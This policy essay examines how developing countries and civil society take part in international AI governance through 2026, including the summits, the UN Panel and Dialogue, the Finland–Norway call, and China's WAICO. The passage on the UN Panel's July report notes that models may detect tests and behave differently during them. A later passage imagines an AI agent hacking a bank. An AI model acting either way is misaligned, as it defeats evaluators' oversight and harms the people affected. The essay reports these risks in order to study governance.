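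Giving a vote to the countries that have to enforce a rule could make it more effective, since they know what their police, courts and laboratories can do. Which countries get a vote would depend on the rule, because very few would have to enforce one on giant training runs but nearly all would have to enforce one on biological design tools. A country that only has to recognise a dangerous file on a local server may need no more than a prompt warning and someone trained to act on it.

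### Knowledge

Whether an AI system works depends partly on where people use it, so a nurse who uses software to rank patients may notice failures that its developers never tested for, such as errors in a local language. Rule-makers who never hear from her could approve the software based on tests done elsewhere.

Local history is another argument for wider inclusion. Png cites South Africa's Smart ID, which reminded some citizens of the apartheid-era law that classified people by race. An engineer checking the card's security could miss that association. Podar and colleagues point to mobile money in Kenya, which lifted 194,000 households out of poverty but exposed people to new kinds of fraud and unclear prices. Regulators who have dealt with those problems may have useful advice for countries where AI agents are starting to make payments.

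Local knowledge has limits. A nurse can report that a model's ranking was wrong, but she probably can't tell whether the cause was the language, the training data or a badly designed form. Someone with access to the model has to find out. The need for local knowledge is a reason to hear from people like her and exchange information with them, but it isn't by itself a reason to give them a vote, even when their evidence is essential.

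Critics worry that a broad agenda will crowd out catastrophic risk. A two-day meeting that has to cover job losses, water use, bias and engineered diseases may cover none of them well. The international summits moved away from safety as they went on. *Architecture Without an Architect* (Chesterman, 2026) says that the 2025 meeting replaced "AI Safety" with "AI Action", and that many attendees found it more like a trade show. The Delhi summit of 2026 then shifted the agenda towards development. But Britain and the United States had also renamed their safety institutes by the time Chesterman describes, so Southern attendance can't be the whole explanation.

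There is also evidence that a wide group of countries can agree about catastrophic risk. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* lists 27 countries and the EU as signatories to a ministerial statement made in Seoul in 2024. UNCTAD classes twelve of the 27 as developing economies, including India, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda. All the signatories agreed that frontier AI could pose severe risks if it helped non-state groups develop or use chemical or biological weapons.

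Signing the Seoul statement required very little of countries, and Nigeria, which signed it, complained about "paranoia" two years later. Giving catastrophic risks their own meetings and staff would be safer, because they wouldn't have to compete with jobs and water for time at a two-day summit.

### Bargaining power

One argument for wider inclusion is based on bargaining power rather than a moral premise. AI companies and their home governments need things that Southern countries control. Because Southern countries can refuse to supply these things or attach conditions, it would be in the interest of the companies and governments to offer those countries a place in the talks. At the UN in September 2026, the prime minister of the Democratic Republic of Congo linked AI infrastructure to critical minerals such as cobalt.

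The power that countries get from minerals, markets, data and UN votes varies a lot. A government that stops mineral exports loses income at once, while its customers can look for other suppliers. India can require safety tests for access to its very large market, but Malawi's market is too small for most companies to care. Data is useful in a negotiation only before a company has copied it. The G77 has a majority of votes at the UN, but it can't order an American company to delay a model's release.

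Only countries with enough bargaining power can use it to win a real vote. Giving votes on this basis can conflict with legitimacy, because a poor country with no minerals and few customers may suffer just as much from a bad rule as a more powerful one. Joining a bloc helps such a country, provided the larger members don't trade away its interests.

The usual objection to including more countries is that small groups agree faster, and it is particularly relevant to AI governance. A country with something valuable to withhold can also hold up a deal. Adan accepts that a larger, more varied group could prolong negotiations or even cause them to fail.

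She replies with two failed agreements, the Multilateral Agreement on Investment and the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement, which she suggests faltered because they made excluded countries mistrustful. But France pulled out of the investment talks in 1998, and the European Parliament rejected the counterfeiting agreement in 2012. This weakens her examples, because it shows that opposition in rich countries was a major reason the agreements failed.

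Adan's warning about rival coalitions has held up better. She expected China to gain influence if Western countries left the South out. By September 2026, Pakistan was describing itself as a founding member of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation, a Chinese initiative, according to Geo News' *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion* (2026). If two groups write different rules, they'll have to negotiate later, which may take up the time saved at the start.

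Limiting what an agreement covers is another way to save time. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed narrow agreements that all countries could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. A short agreement on one danger can include nearly every country without taking years to negotiate, but it would postpone most of the South's other concerns.

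### Png's critique of "inclusive" governance

Png doubts that inclusion will achieve much if institutions stay as they are. The paper describes a "paradox of participation", in which a body can include people in fair proportion while the harm to them continues, because others still control the money, the agenda and the final decision. Png also borrows the Bolivian scholar Silvia Rivera Cusicanqui's term *gatopardismo*, which means calling for revolutionary change while altering existing power only on the surface. The terms of participation can also be unfair, since global AI initiatives often ask civil society groups to contribute without pay.

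Png proposes three roles for Southern actors, by which the paper means governments, companies, universities and civil society:

- **Challenging exclusionary institutions.** Governments can contest trade and patent rules, and activists can go to court or campaign against facial recognition. The Kenyan identity case belongs here, and it shows that the institution under challenge may be a Southern government.
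- **Interpreting harm.** Affected people would help decide what counts as a harm and what to do about it, which goes further than supplying examples for others to classify. Png supports standards that are comparable between countries instead of identical everywhere, since privacy, for instance, can mean different things in different places.
- **Providing other ways to govern.** Inside institutions, this means sharing decisions with affected communities, as programmes in Brazil, Mexico, India and the United States have done with budgets, schools and policing. Outside them, Southern states can work together through blocs such as the G77. People can also build their own alternatives, such as data that a local community collects and owns.

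It is hard to combine helping to make a board's decisions with challenging them in court. An activist who joins a board may find it awkward to sue it later, so it would probably be better for different organisations to do the two jobs.

Comparable standards are also in tension with the argument from effectiveness. Podar and colleagues want aligned standards and use aviation as their model, because common safety rules protect passengers everywhere. Each position can be right about different subjects. Countries can reasonably have different privacy rules for clinic records, but if one country lets people publish tools for making a pathogen, its neighbours are in danger too.

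Png explains why a seat in AI governance may change little, but is less specific about how to shift power. Png concludes by calling for governance processes to find "mechanisms and protocols" for doing so, but does not design one for AI. The paper dates from June 2022, before ChatGPT, and contains little on how to control frontier models.

### The call by Finland and Norway

A call by Finland and Norway in September 2026 is a good test of these arguments. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, had compared AI companies to arms makers. Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026) quotes him as saying that the government would have stepped in if three heads of military companies had warned they were losing control of their products.

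*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, published by the President of the Republic of Finland on 21 September 2026, asks companies to accept mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation, and to give evaluators enough access to judge the risks. Its signatories want governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that countries in all regions have access to expertise and trusted evaluation. They also ask UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when a model crosses a capability threshold.

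Leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission signed at the launch. Seven of the 20 countries are Southern by UNCTAD's list: Bahrain, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. None of the 20 is in Latin America or South Asia. By 25 September, 26 countries had signed, still not including the United States or China, according to Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026).

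The call does only moderately well on legitimacy. Any leader can endorse it, but the published version doesn't show whether Kenya or South Africa changed any of the wording, and it gives citizens no opportunity to be heard.

Adan worried about agreements among the leading developers that left out everyone else. This agreement has the opposite problem with effectiveness, because it has signatories on several continents but lacks the two countries whose companies build most frontier models. The signatories can't make a company in California submit to tests, although they could refuse to let it sell untested models in their own markets. That bargaining power matters as much to Germany and Canada as to Kenya.

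Under the text, every region would receive expertise, but there is little about how regions would contribute evidence. Governments would share reports of serious incidents, but software that misreads symptoms in one district might never qualify as one. However, Kenya and South Africa signed a document mainly about frontier models, which is further evidence that wider participation need not displace attention to catastrophic risk.

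Teige (2026) reports in *Finland's AI Safety Push* that on 9 November governments, researchers and some of the largest AI companies pledged to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings about serious incidents.

### Pakistan's warning about gatekeeping

Pakistan was not among the first signatories. Its foreign minister, Mohammad Ishaq Dar, told the Security Council on 23 September that efforts to pace frontier AI must not become "a new form of gatekeeping". But he did want humans to limit the speed and nature of future AI capabilities, Geo News reports.

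Dar was concerned about who would set the limits. He argued that if a few countries or companies choose the pace and use restrictions to hold others back, existing divides will grow, and a safety policy could become a strategy of "technological exclusion". Since everyone would bear the risks of uncontrolled AI, he said, a handful of companies or governments shouldn't decide how to manage them. He wanted the decisions made in UN forums open to all states.

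Whether his argument holds depends on what the rule restricts. A limit on building more capable models would, by itself, narrow the gap, because developers in Pakistan could keep improving while those in California waited. The gap would widen if the rule also kept chips, models or technical knowledge from countries that are behind. It could also widen if leading companies kept privately using powerful models they weren't allowed to release.

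Restrictions on access are a realistic worry. The European AI Forum's *No Surprise, No Wake-Up Call* (2026) protested against a US directive in June 2026 to block foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The group's complaint was about Europe, so wealthier countries can lose access too. AMC Insights (2026), published by Uppsala University, warns mid-sized economies that depending on foreign models exposes them to the "selective withholding" of frontier capabilities, and suggests that they pool computing power, energy, talent and data to build their own. Few of the poorest countries have much to contribute to such a pool.

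### Rules that would answer the warning

An AI treaty that let the leading countries keep their capabilities but barred others from developing them would invite the response Pakistan gave to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. That treaty recognises as nuclear powers only the states that had tested a weapon before 1967, and bars all other members from acquiring one. Pakistan never joined, and tested its own weapons in 1998.

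Several design choices could make a pacing rule fairer, each at some cost.

| Rule design | How it would answer Pakistan | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Limits apply to any model with a given dangerous capability, including models used only inside a company | Leading developers can't exempt themselves | Inspectors need access to American and Chinese companies |
| Access depends on the intended use and on security, not nationality | A hospital in Karachi gets the same terms as one in Boston | Some dangerous users will pass the checks |
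| Restrictions expire unless states renew them with published evidence | A temporary safety measure can't quietly become permanent | The danger may outlast the deadline |
| The same binding text guarantees poorer countries computing time, training and help with testing | Countries that accept limits get something in return | Rich countries have to pay |

The call by Finland and Norway aims to strengthen oversight "without widening the gap between countries" in access to AI's benefits, and proposes an institution that would respond to capability thresholds. But it doesn't specify who would choose the thresholds or pay for the expertise it promises to every region.

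Pakistan's best claim to a vote is on the choice of thresholds, because a threshold would bind its developers as well as protect its people. One option is to require two majorities, one among the states that host frontier developers and one among all the others, so that neither group could impose a threshold alone. Voting this way would be too slow in an emergency. If evaluators found that a new model could help an amateur make a pathogen, they would need the power to halt its release at once. The states could then have, say, 90 days to confirm or lift the halt.

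## How states gain a voice: summits and UN bodies

Governments that have had little say in AI safety can seek more influence at the AI summits, which a different country hosts each time, and at the United Nations, where every member state has a seat. Since July 2026 they have also been able to join a new organisation that China launched in Shanghai.

No summit or UN body has yet produced a text that obliges a company to change or withdraw an AI system. Governments still want seats because a non-binding text can influence later laws, budgets and tests. For example, a health minister who wants to refuse software untested in local languages has a stronger case if she can quote a declaration her president signed.

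### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The host of an AI summit has a good deal of power because it decides whom to invite, picks the themes and usually writes the first draft of the declaration. Other governments then ask for changes. There is no vote, and a government that dislikes the final wording can decline to sign.

| Summit | Host | Countries that signed the main text | Large powers |
|---|---|---|---|
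| Bletchley, November 2023 | United Kingdom | 28 | China and the United States both signed |
| Seoul, May 2024 | South Korea, with the United Kingdom | 27 | China did not sign |
| Paris, February 2025 | France, with India as co-chair | About 60 | The United States and the United Kingdom did not sign |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | India | 86 | The United States signed |

These counts leave out the European Union, and the Seoul figure is for the ministers' statement on severe risks.

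Thirteen of the 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration are in the Global South according to UNCTAD's list, including Brazil, China, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The South was well represented among the guests, but Britain invited only a small group of countries. Most Southern governments therefore had no influence on the declaration, which warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable AI models.

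The number of signatories has tripled since then, but they signed a different text. As the summits turned towards development, a country could sign without taking any particular view of frontier AI, so the increase doesn't mean that three times as many governments share the Bletchley warning.

The most lasting result of the Bletchley summit is the International AI Safety Report. Bengio and colleagues explain that the nations that attended mandated it and that 29 nations nominated advisers for the 2026 edition. Few summit promises since then have been as easy to check as the promise to produce it, because a named chair had to publish a report that anyone could look for.

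### The New Delhi declaration

The New Delhi summit was the first in the series to be hosted by a developing country, and tens of thousands of people attended, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Global summit calls for secure trustworthy robust AI* (2026). It ran from 16 to 20 February, and the declaration followed on 21 February.

India used its position as host to widen the agenda. Al Jundi's *86 Nations Call for Safe and Trustworthy AI at India Summit* lists seven working groups, one of which dealt with safety and reliability. The other six covered skills, social inclusion, resilience and efficiency, science, fair access to resources, and economic growth. Most of these subjects are close to what the G77 asks for and had been marginal at Bletchley.

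The declaration is voluntary. It describes secure, trustworthy and robust AI as "foundational to building trust and maximising societal and economic benefits". Dawn (2026) reports that it emphasises retraining to prepare people for an AI-driven economy, and that it calls for energy-efficient systems because AI needs more and more natural resources.

The sentence on safety gives a reason to want safe AI, but it doesn't identify a dangerous capability, a test, or anyone required to run one. The Bletchley text at least described the danger. Companies made separate commitments in New Delhi, so governments left some of the detail to firms they might later regulate.

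Another weakness is that none of the seven working groups had human rights as its subject, although inclusion overlaps with rights. Retraining may help a clerk who loses her job, but it doesn't entitle her to learn why software rejected her next job application or to challenge the decision.

Analysts had expected little, because the summit's focus was broad and earlier summits had made vague promises. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who campaigns for AI safety, called the commitments "not completely inconsequential" and thought it most important that there were any at all. That seems about right, because a text that 86 governments, including the United States, are willing to sign can't contain much that any of them opposes.

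India's control of the agenda was also temporary. The next summit will be in Geneva in 2027, so a rich country will choose the themes and can drop any of the seven subjects.

### General Assembly resolution 79/325

At the UN, member states can take part without an invitation from a host. In the Global Digital Compact, a set of commitments from September 2024, they agreed to create a scientific panel on AI and hold a yearly meeting about its governance. They negotiated the details in New York from January 2025, and the General Assembly adopted the result by consensus on 26 August 2025 as resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities*.

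The resolution created the UN Panel, whose 40 experts assess evidence, and the UN Dialogue, where governments and others discuss it. The United Nations' *FAQ* says that the UN Panel will not set rules, enforce standards or prescribe policy, and that the UN Dialogue is not a regulatory or enforcement body. The General Assembly can create bodies like the Panel and the Dialogue and give them work, but it can't order a member state to regulate AI.

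Consensus means that no state objected strongly enough to demand a vote. This gives every government some power over the text, because any of them can threaten to block consensus. Consensus also tends to remove whatever a determined minority dislikes.

Military AI is the largest omission from the remit of both new bodies. Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* shows that the explicit limit to non-military uses entered the draft in June 2025. The UN's advisory body had found that AI in armed conflict was one of the regional priorities missing from earlier initiatives. The UN Panel also excludes malicious uses of chemical and biological technology where they concern the military.

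Developing countries also lost an argument about control of the UN Panel. Tony Oweke, who negotiated for a bloc of 134 of them, describes the dispute in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The bloc wanted governments to have a modest link to the panel for giving administrative guidance, and a larger role in nominating experts. Northern governments strongly opposed any channel for political influence. Both sides wanted to keep technology companies at a distance.

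The UN's climate panel, the IPCC, gives governments a stronger version of the role the bloc was asking for. They help define the IPCC's questions, review its drafts and approve its summaries for policymakers. An IPCC assessment takes six or seven years, whereas the UN Panel on AI has to report every year on a technology that changes within months.

Small states may be better off with an independent panel, provided enough of its members know their circumstances. If governments had to approve the panel's summary line by line, Malawi could insist on a sentence about, say, farming advice in Chichewa, but the United States and China could also insist on deleting one, and they can send far more people to the meeting.

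Oweke's more worrying point is that governments couldn't agree on detailed operating principles. They adopted a vague resolution that doesn't specify who sets the panel's rules of procedure. At the IPCC, a plenary of all member states sets these rules.

### Who sits on the UN Panel

The UN ran an open call for panel members from 25 September to 31 October 2025 and received more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries. The Secretary-General recommended 40 people, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 to three-year terms. The first criterion was expertise, followed by a mix of disciplines, regions and genders, with "due consideration" for government nominees. No more than two members may share a nationality. The 19 women and 21 men on the panel serve in a personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest.

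In March the members elected Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa as co-chairs. Bengio is a Canadian computer scientist who also chairs the International AI Safety Report, and Ressa is a journalist from the Philippines who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

The nationalities in the UN Panel's July report give the following regional balance.

| UN regional group | Member states | Share of states | Panel members | Share of panel |
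|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 54 | 28% | 8 | 20% |
| Asia-Pacific | 54 | 28% | 10 | 25% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 17% | 4 | 10% |
| Eastern Europe | 23 | 12% | 3 | 8% |
| Western Europe and others | 29 | 15% | 15 | 38% |

The Western group's share of the members is two and a half times its share of states. Even so, 21 of the 40 members (19 excluding China) come from countries that UNCTAD classes as developing. This is possible because the UN's regional groups don't follow the North-South divide. Türkiye, for example, is in the Western group, while Japan and South Korea are in the Asia-Pacific group.

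A member's nationality is also a poor guide to where they work. Adji Bousso Dieng, the member from Senegal, teaches at Princeton, and Nigeria's Rita Orji is a professor in Canada. They may know a great deal about AI in West Africa, but they don't depend on the region's electricity grid or research budgets. Oweke reports that four of the 40 members have their main job at large American technology firms, and doubts that the panel can stay free of the industry's influence.

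The UN Panel's donors are Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, an American philanthropic organisation. No Southern government is among them. The donations don't prove bias, since the panel's members promise not to take instructions from any government or other source. But a panel that depends on donations could lose its support staff if a donor stops giving.

### The UN Panel's July report

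The panel first met in March 2026 and had about three months to write its preliminary report. It met once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times online. The United Nations published the report in July as a broad consensus, which means no member had to endorse every point.

On safety, the panel found that companies largely design the tests for their own models, and that government experts mostly see only the data developers choose to share. Models can memorise the answers to public tests. They may also detect tests and behave differently during them. The panel concluded that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking. These findings are close to the narrow meaning of AI safety, and they come from a body with a Southern majority.

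The panel treats the gap between countries as a safety problem too. Most governments, including many in rich countries, lack the expertise to assess frontier models. The South is especially vulnerable to misuse because it has fewer ways to limit the damage. Models also produce unsafe answers more readily in low-resource languages, which have little digital text for training and testing AI. Safeguards designed elsewhere may not fit local threats, and the report gives the example of a scam in East Africa that uses local languages and mobile money.

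Some of the findings are encouraging. In India, AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, working with an existing network of clinics that could treat the patients it identified. The panel estimates that over 1,000 of the world's roughly 7,000 languages now have the social, digital and data foundations to be included meaningfully in AI systems.

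The panel sees both benefits and risks in open-weight models, which anyone can download and adapt. A hospital that runs one can keep patient records on its own machines, and the developer can't cut off access. But other users can remove the safeguards, and the developer can't see them do it. The panel doesn't recommend for or against such models, since its mandate is to inform policy without prescribing it.

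It also acknowledges that most economic studies cover rich countries, large firms and formal jobs, so they reveal little about a street trader in Dhaka. Employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI has fallen by roughly 15% in relative terms, while Danish data show almost no effect. Because the results differ so much between two rich countries, neither set can be safely applied to Bangladesh.

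### The November report on building capacity

The UN Panel published a thematic brief on 22 November 2026. Its main finding is that a country can develop AI capacity without building a frontier model. It can use an existing system, adapt an open one or build its own, and the choice should depend on the problem, the money available and national priorities (Xinhua, *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity*, 2026).

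The panel thinks governments can adapt language models at modest cost by using open models, rented computing power and carefully chosen local data. This undermines the strongest version of the sovereignty argument, that a country without its own large models has no real control. The panel also found that data has the highest value for reuse but currently attracts the least investment. For example, a clinic, a bank and a school could all use the same recorded conversations in Wolof, but each would need its own software.

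The UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* adds that tests written with native speakers let countries see how a system performs in their languages. AI tools for specific tasks in health and farming have already brought documented benefits. Counting chips and training courses measures only part of a country's AI capacity, because the country also needs institutions that can evaluate and govern the AI it uses.

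*UN Panel Urges Global South Countries to build AI Systems* (Boechat, 2026) reports some of the brief's figures. About two billion people, almost a quarter of humanity, had no internet access in 2026. Between April and June, 28.8% of working-age people in the North used generative AI, compared with 16.2% in the South. Rich countries have gaps too. Among OECD members, 83% have a body responsible for AI in the public sector, but only 39% require a risk assessment before officials start using a system.

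Boechat's headline makes the advice sound firmer than it is, since building a system is only one of the panel's three routes. The panel is probably too optimistic in its view, reported by Xinhua, that countries taking these routes can sidestep many AI risks. A small model for crop diseases avoids many of the problems of a large one, but it doesn't protect a farmer's bank from someone abroad who attacks it with a frontier model.

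### The UN Dialogue in Geneva

All 193 UN member states could attend the first UN Dialogue on 6 and 7 July 2026. Published attendance figures range from 111 to more than 3,000 because they count different things.

- **More than 3,000** is the number of people. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* adds that they included over 60 ministers and representatives of more than 1,000 organisations.
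- **163** is the number of countries that sent delegations, which the UN's own page on the Dialogue also gives. At least 30 member states therefore sent nobody.
- **111** is how many of the participating countries had never taken part in any discussion on AI, according to UN Secretary-General António Guterres, as allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reports.

Guterres's figure can't be literally true, because the General Assembly had adopted resolutions on AI before the Dialogue, and the African Union had agreed a continental strategy. He may have meant something like the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI's count of 118 countries, which covers only seven initiatives outside the UN. The figure of 163 is the best measure of attendance by states, but it doesn't show whether they spoke or changed anything.

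The General Assembly had settled most of the agenda a year earlier, in a list of subjects in resolution 79/325. The list includes access to high-performance computing in developing countries, and open-source software, data and models. The United Nations planned for up to two thematic discussions at once, each with one co-chair from a government and one from outside government. Rebecca Finlay, for example, whose organisation brings companies and civil society together, describes co-leading the safety session in *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* (2026).

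Parallel sessions save time but disadvantage small delegations. A country with one delegate has to choose between, for example, a session on safety and one on access to computing power, while a large mission can cover both and share notes afterwards.

Two ambassadors, Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, chaired the whole meeting and wrote the summary. UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out the four areas in which they saw views converging:

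1. AI holds great promise for development, provided countries weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access.
2. Gaps in infrastructure, computing power, data and skills still determine which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI, so they need sustained investment and cooperation.
3. Everyone must consider human rights, and especially the protection of children, throughout the life of an AI system.
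4. No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place to bring them together.

The first two areas show that developing countries succeeded in making capacity a central concern. The third explicitly mentions human rights, which the G77's statement did not. Co-chairs can include such a point more easily than negotiators because they write the summary on their own authority. But no government has agreed to the wording, so any government can later disown it.

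Some subjects were not included in the four areas. Guterres had told the Dialogue that his priorities were safety, red lines, capacity and transparency, according to IISD, a research institute that follows UN meetings. The co-chairs reported convergence on capacity, but not on red lines or on any duty to test models. This fairly reflects the very different views on regulation among the governments present. It also means a minister can't cite the summary to demand test results from a company.

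The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) had suggested a more ambitious plan to work towards a global roadmap with specific products, including a common framework for evaluating frontier models. This would have given later meetings a way to measure progress.

The next Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. The president of the General Assembly has appointed ambassadors from Saint Kitts and Nevis and from South Korea to chair it. As in 2026, one of the chairs is from a small developing country. This matters because the chairs decide what counts as convergence.

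### The Bridgetown safety summit

Barbados and the UN co-hosted a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown on 23 November 2026. Three days earlier, organisers expected about 150 participants, in person and online, including ministers from Norway and Finland, a senior American diplomat and Chinese experts, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). More than 250 representatives of governments, companies, safety institutes, universities and civil society took part, according to a Chinese-language Xinhua report published after the summit. French president Emmanuel Macron and Microsoft president Brad Smith sent video messages.

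The hosts hadn't planned to negotiate a text. The summit instead issued the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, which asks governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the South. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that participants also wanted stronger institutions for managing AI risks and shared regional pools of chips to give every country a basic level of computing power.

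The main safety proposal was for member states to start discussing a "multilateral AI Risk Management Framework". It would include common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, independent evaluation of advanced models, and support so that every country can put these into practice. Guterres wants states to develop it within a year. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, had said that countries could use the framework to build their own safety systems, and that it would not be a treaty or regulation.

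Guterres has proposed a Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building, and the Call to Action includes a request for others to invest, but neither the UN's news report nor Xinhua's mentions a pledge of any specific sum. To illustrate the need, Gill cited World Bank figures showing that high-income countries have 500 teams that respond to computer security incidents, while low-income countries have six. A country without such a team could sign the new framework and still have no one to respond if its hospital records disappeared.

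Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, made the most concrete suggestions. She agreed that a frontier AI company should have to pay if one of its agents hacked a bank in Barbados, and that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to the company's models in an emergency. She wanted this to be a condition of sale.

Barbados could impose such a condition without a treaty by putting it in its own contracts. But it would stop only systems Barbados had bought, not an agent attacking a bank from a server abroad or an open-weight model on someone's laptop. Barbados is also a very small market, so a company might give up the sale rather than accept the condition. Caribbean governments would have a better chance if they all insisted on the same clause.

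Macron made a similar proposal on a larger scale, arguing that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security before entering a market. By his count, 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed it. The call by Finland and Norway had the support of 32 states by then, up from 26 in September. Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety* reports that Finland's minister, Lulu Ranne, believed Bridgetown had heeded that call.

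### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

Twenty-nine countries signed an agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026 to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) names Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan and Russia among the founding members. Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed for China, and Guterres attended the ceremony.

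WAICO will be an independent intergovernmental organisation headquartered in Shanghai. Under the agreement, it will uphold the purposes of the UN Charter and promote AI that is beneficial, safe and fair. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) describes the agreement as a treaty, which gives WAICO a firmer legal basis than a summit. Unlike most summit declarations, a treaty can give an organisation a budget, staff and duties for its members.

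Xinhua's account of the signing omits two important details: when the agreement takes effect and how members will vote. Governments normally have to ratify a treaty after signing it, and the organisation can't fully operate until enough of them have.

How much influence a country like Laos gains from membership will depend largely on the voting rule. With one vote per state, Laos would formally equal China. If votes depended on financial contributions, China would probably dominate. In the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China also initiated, votes depend mostly on capital. China holds about 26% of them, enough to block any decision that needs a three-quarters majority. Even with equal votes, the host country would have an advantage if it supplied most of the money, staff and computing power.

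WAICO could be useful to its members whatever China's motives are. Poorer members mainly need training, models and chips, and they may reasonably accept these from whoever offers. Brookings sees an ambition to build an alternative institutional structure for AI governance, but members can still support other initiatives. Kazakhstan, for example, has joined WAICO and has also signed the call by Finland and Norway.

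### Where a seat falls short

The most practical problem is that some delegations are small. The UN Dialogue shared a week in Geneva with two other large meetings, the AI for Good summit and a forum on the information society. The signing in Shanghai came six days after that week ended. The General Assembly followed in September, where 135 leaders raised AI, compared with three in 2017, and Bridgetown followed in November. A foreign ministry with one AI specialist can't prepare properly for all of these, and probably has to read out a statement and leave.

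Geneva drew 163 national delegations but just over 60 ministers, so at least roughly 100 delegations came without one. Officials can be better informed than ministers, but they usually can't commit money or change their government's position during a meeting.

Travel grants would help states attend but not prepare. Neighbouring countries would benefit more from sharing a few specialists who follow the drafts all year, much as G77 members already share a negotiating position. But Belize and Argentina, for example, disagree about regulation, so a shared expert would need instructions both could accept.

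Rival forums add to the workload, but they also give small states some bargaining power. If Shanghai offers training, a government can ask Geneva or Washington to match it. The danger is that forums adopt different tests. A company could then choose the easiest, and a clinic in Vientiane would have to work out which certificate to trust.

It is harder to judge how much the lack of binding text matters. Binding rules take years to negotiate, and the states with frontier developers might refuse to join. Governments have sometimes made voluntary texts binding by writing them into statutes or contracts. Any country with a functioning legislature can do this without American or Chinese consent, but most Southern countries lack the large markets that can make companies comply.

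A voluntary promise also needs someone to check whether governments keep it, and nobody does this for most AI promises. The 86 countries that signed in New Delhi don't have to report to anyone on retraining. The UN Panel has listed dozens of governance measures in use but found little evidence about how well they work.

Tracking promises would cost little compared with another summit. The UN could keep a public list of each promise, with the government or company responsible, the amount pledged, the deadline and the evidence of delivery. Countries might respond by promising less, but a shorter list of real commitments would be more useful to a health minister than a long declaration. The proposed framework on AI risk would be a good first entry because it has a deadline of November 2027. Guterres set that deadline but leaves office at the end of December 2026.

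## How civil society takes part in international meetings

Civil society means organisations outside government and business, such as rights groups, unions and community associations. They have no vote at the AI summits or the UN Dialogue, so they have to persuade the people who write the final text. Organisers describe these meetings as multistakeholder, meaning that companies, researchers and civil society can take part alongside governments, though seldom with equal power.

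Suppose a nurses' union wants AI software tested in local languages before clinics buy it. The union could drop out at any of five steps before its request reached the summary of the UN Dialogue: answering a call for input, registering, travelling to Geneva, getting a turn to speak and persuading the co-chairs to include it.

### From the call for input to the follow-up

South Centre's *Inputs to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) responds to a letter of 18 March in which the co-chairs asked organisations for their priorities. The Global South Alliance dated its response 30 April, so its members had about six weeks to agree on a text. Groups that already follow the UN can meet such a deadline, but a nurses' union may never hear of the call. The timing was awkward even for specialists, because the co-chairs released their draft themes after the submission form. The Centre for Communication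 Governance (2026), at National Law University Delhi, therefore had to explain its priorities using the General Assembly's older list.

Sending a written contribution is the cheapest way to take part, because it doesn't require a flight. According to ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026), the UN received more than 1,500 of them. *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026) adds that over half came from Asia and Africa, and that civil society sent more than any other group. People who lack internet access or can't write in a language the officials read are the most likely to be left out.

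Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first. Most of the other groups put safety first, which the form worded as "Safe, secure and trustworthy AI". Contributors who chose that option were not necessarily worried mainly about frontier models. The Global South Alliance, for example, chose it while asking the UN Dialogue to move beyond a narrow focus on "AI safety".

Registration excludes people without the backing of a formal organisation. The United Nations did not let people attend the UN Dialogue as individuals. Participants from outside government needed a passport or national identity document and a signed letter on official letterhead, and the organisers reviewed every request. Villagers living beside a data centre might have no organisation to write that letter. A nurse could ask her hospital for one, but the hospital may belong to the ministry whose software she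 wants to criticise.

Those who register still need money and a visa. The Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Global Majority AI Fellowship* offered flights, airport transfers and up to three nights' accommodation in Geneva to experts based in countries that receive development aid. Applicants also had to apply to the UN's support scheme. Someone who arrived the evening before the UN Dialogue would have used up the third night by the morning of 8 July, when civil society groups and their partners held a full day of meetings. The foundation did not offer to replace wages lost by attending.

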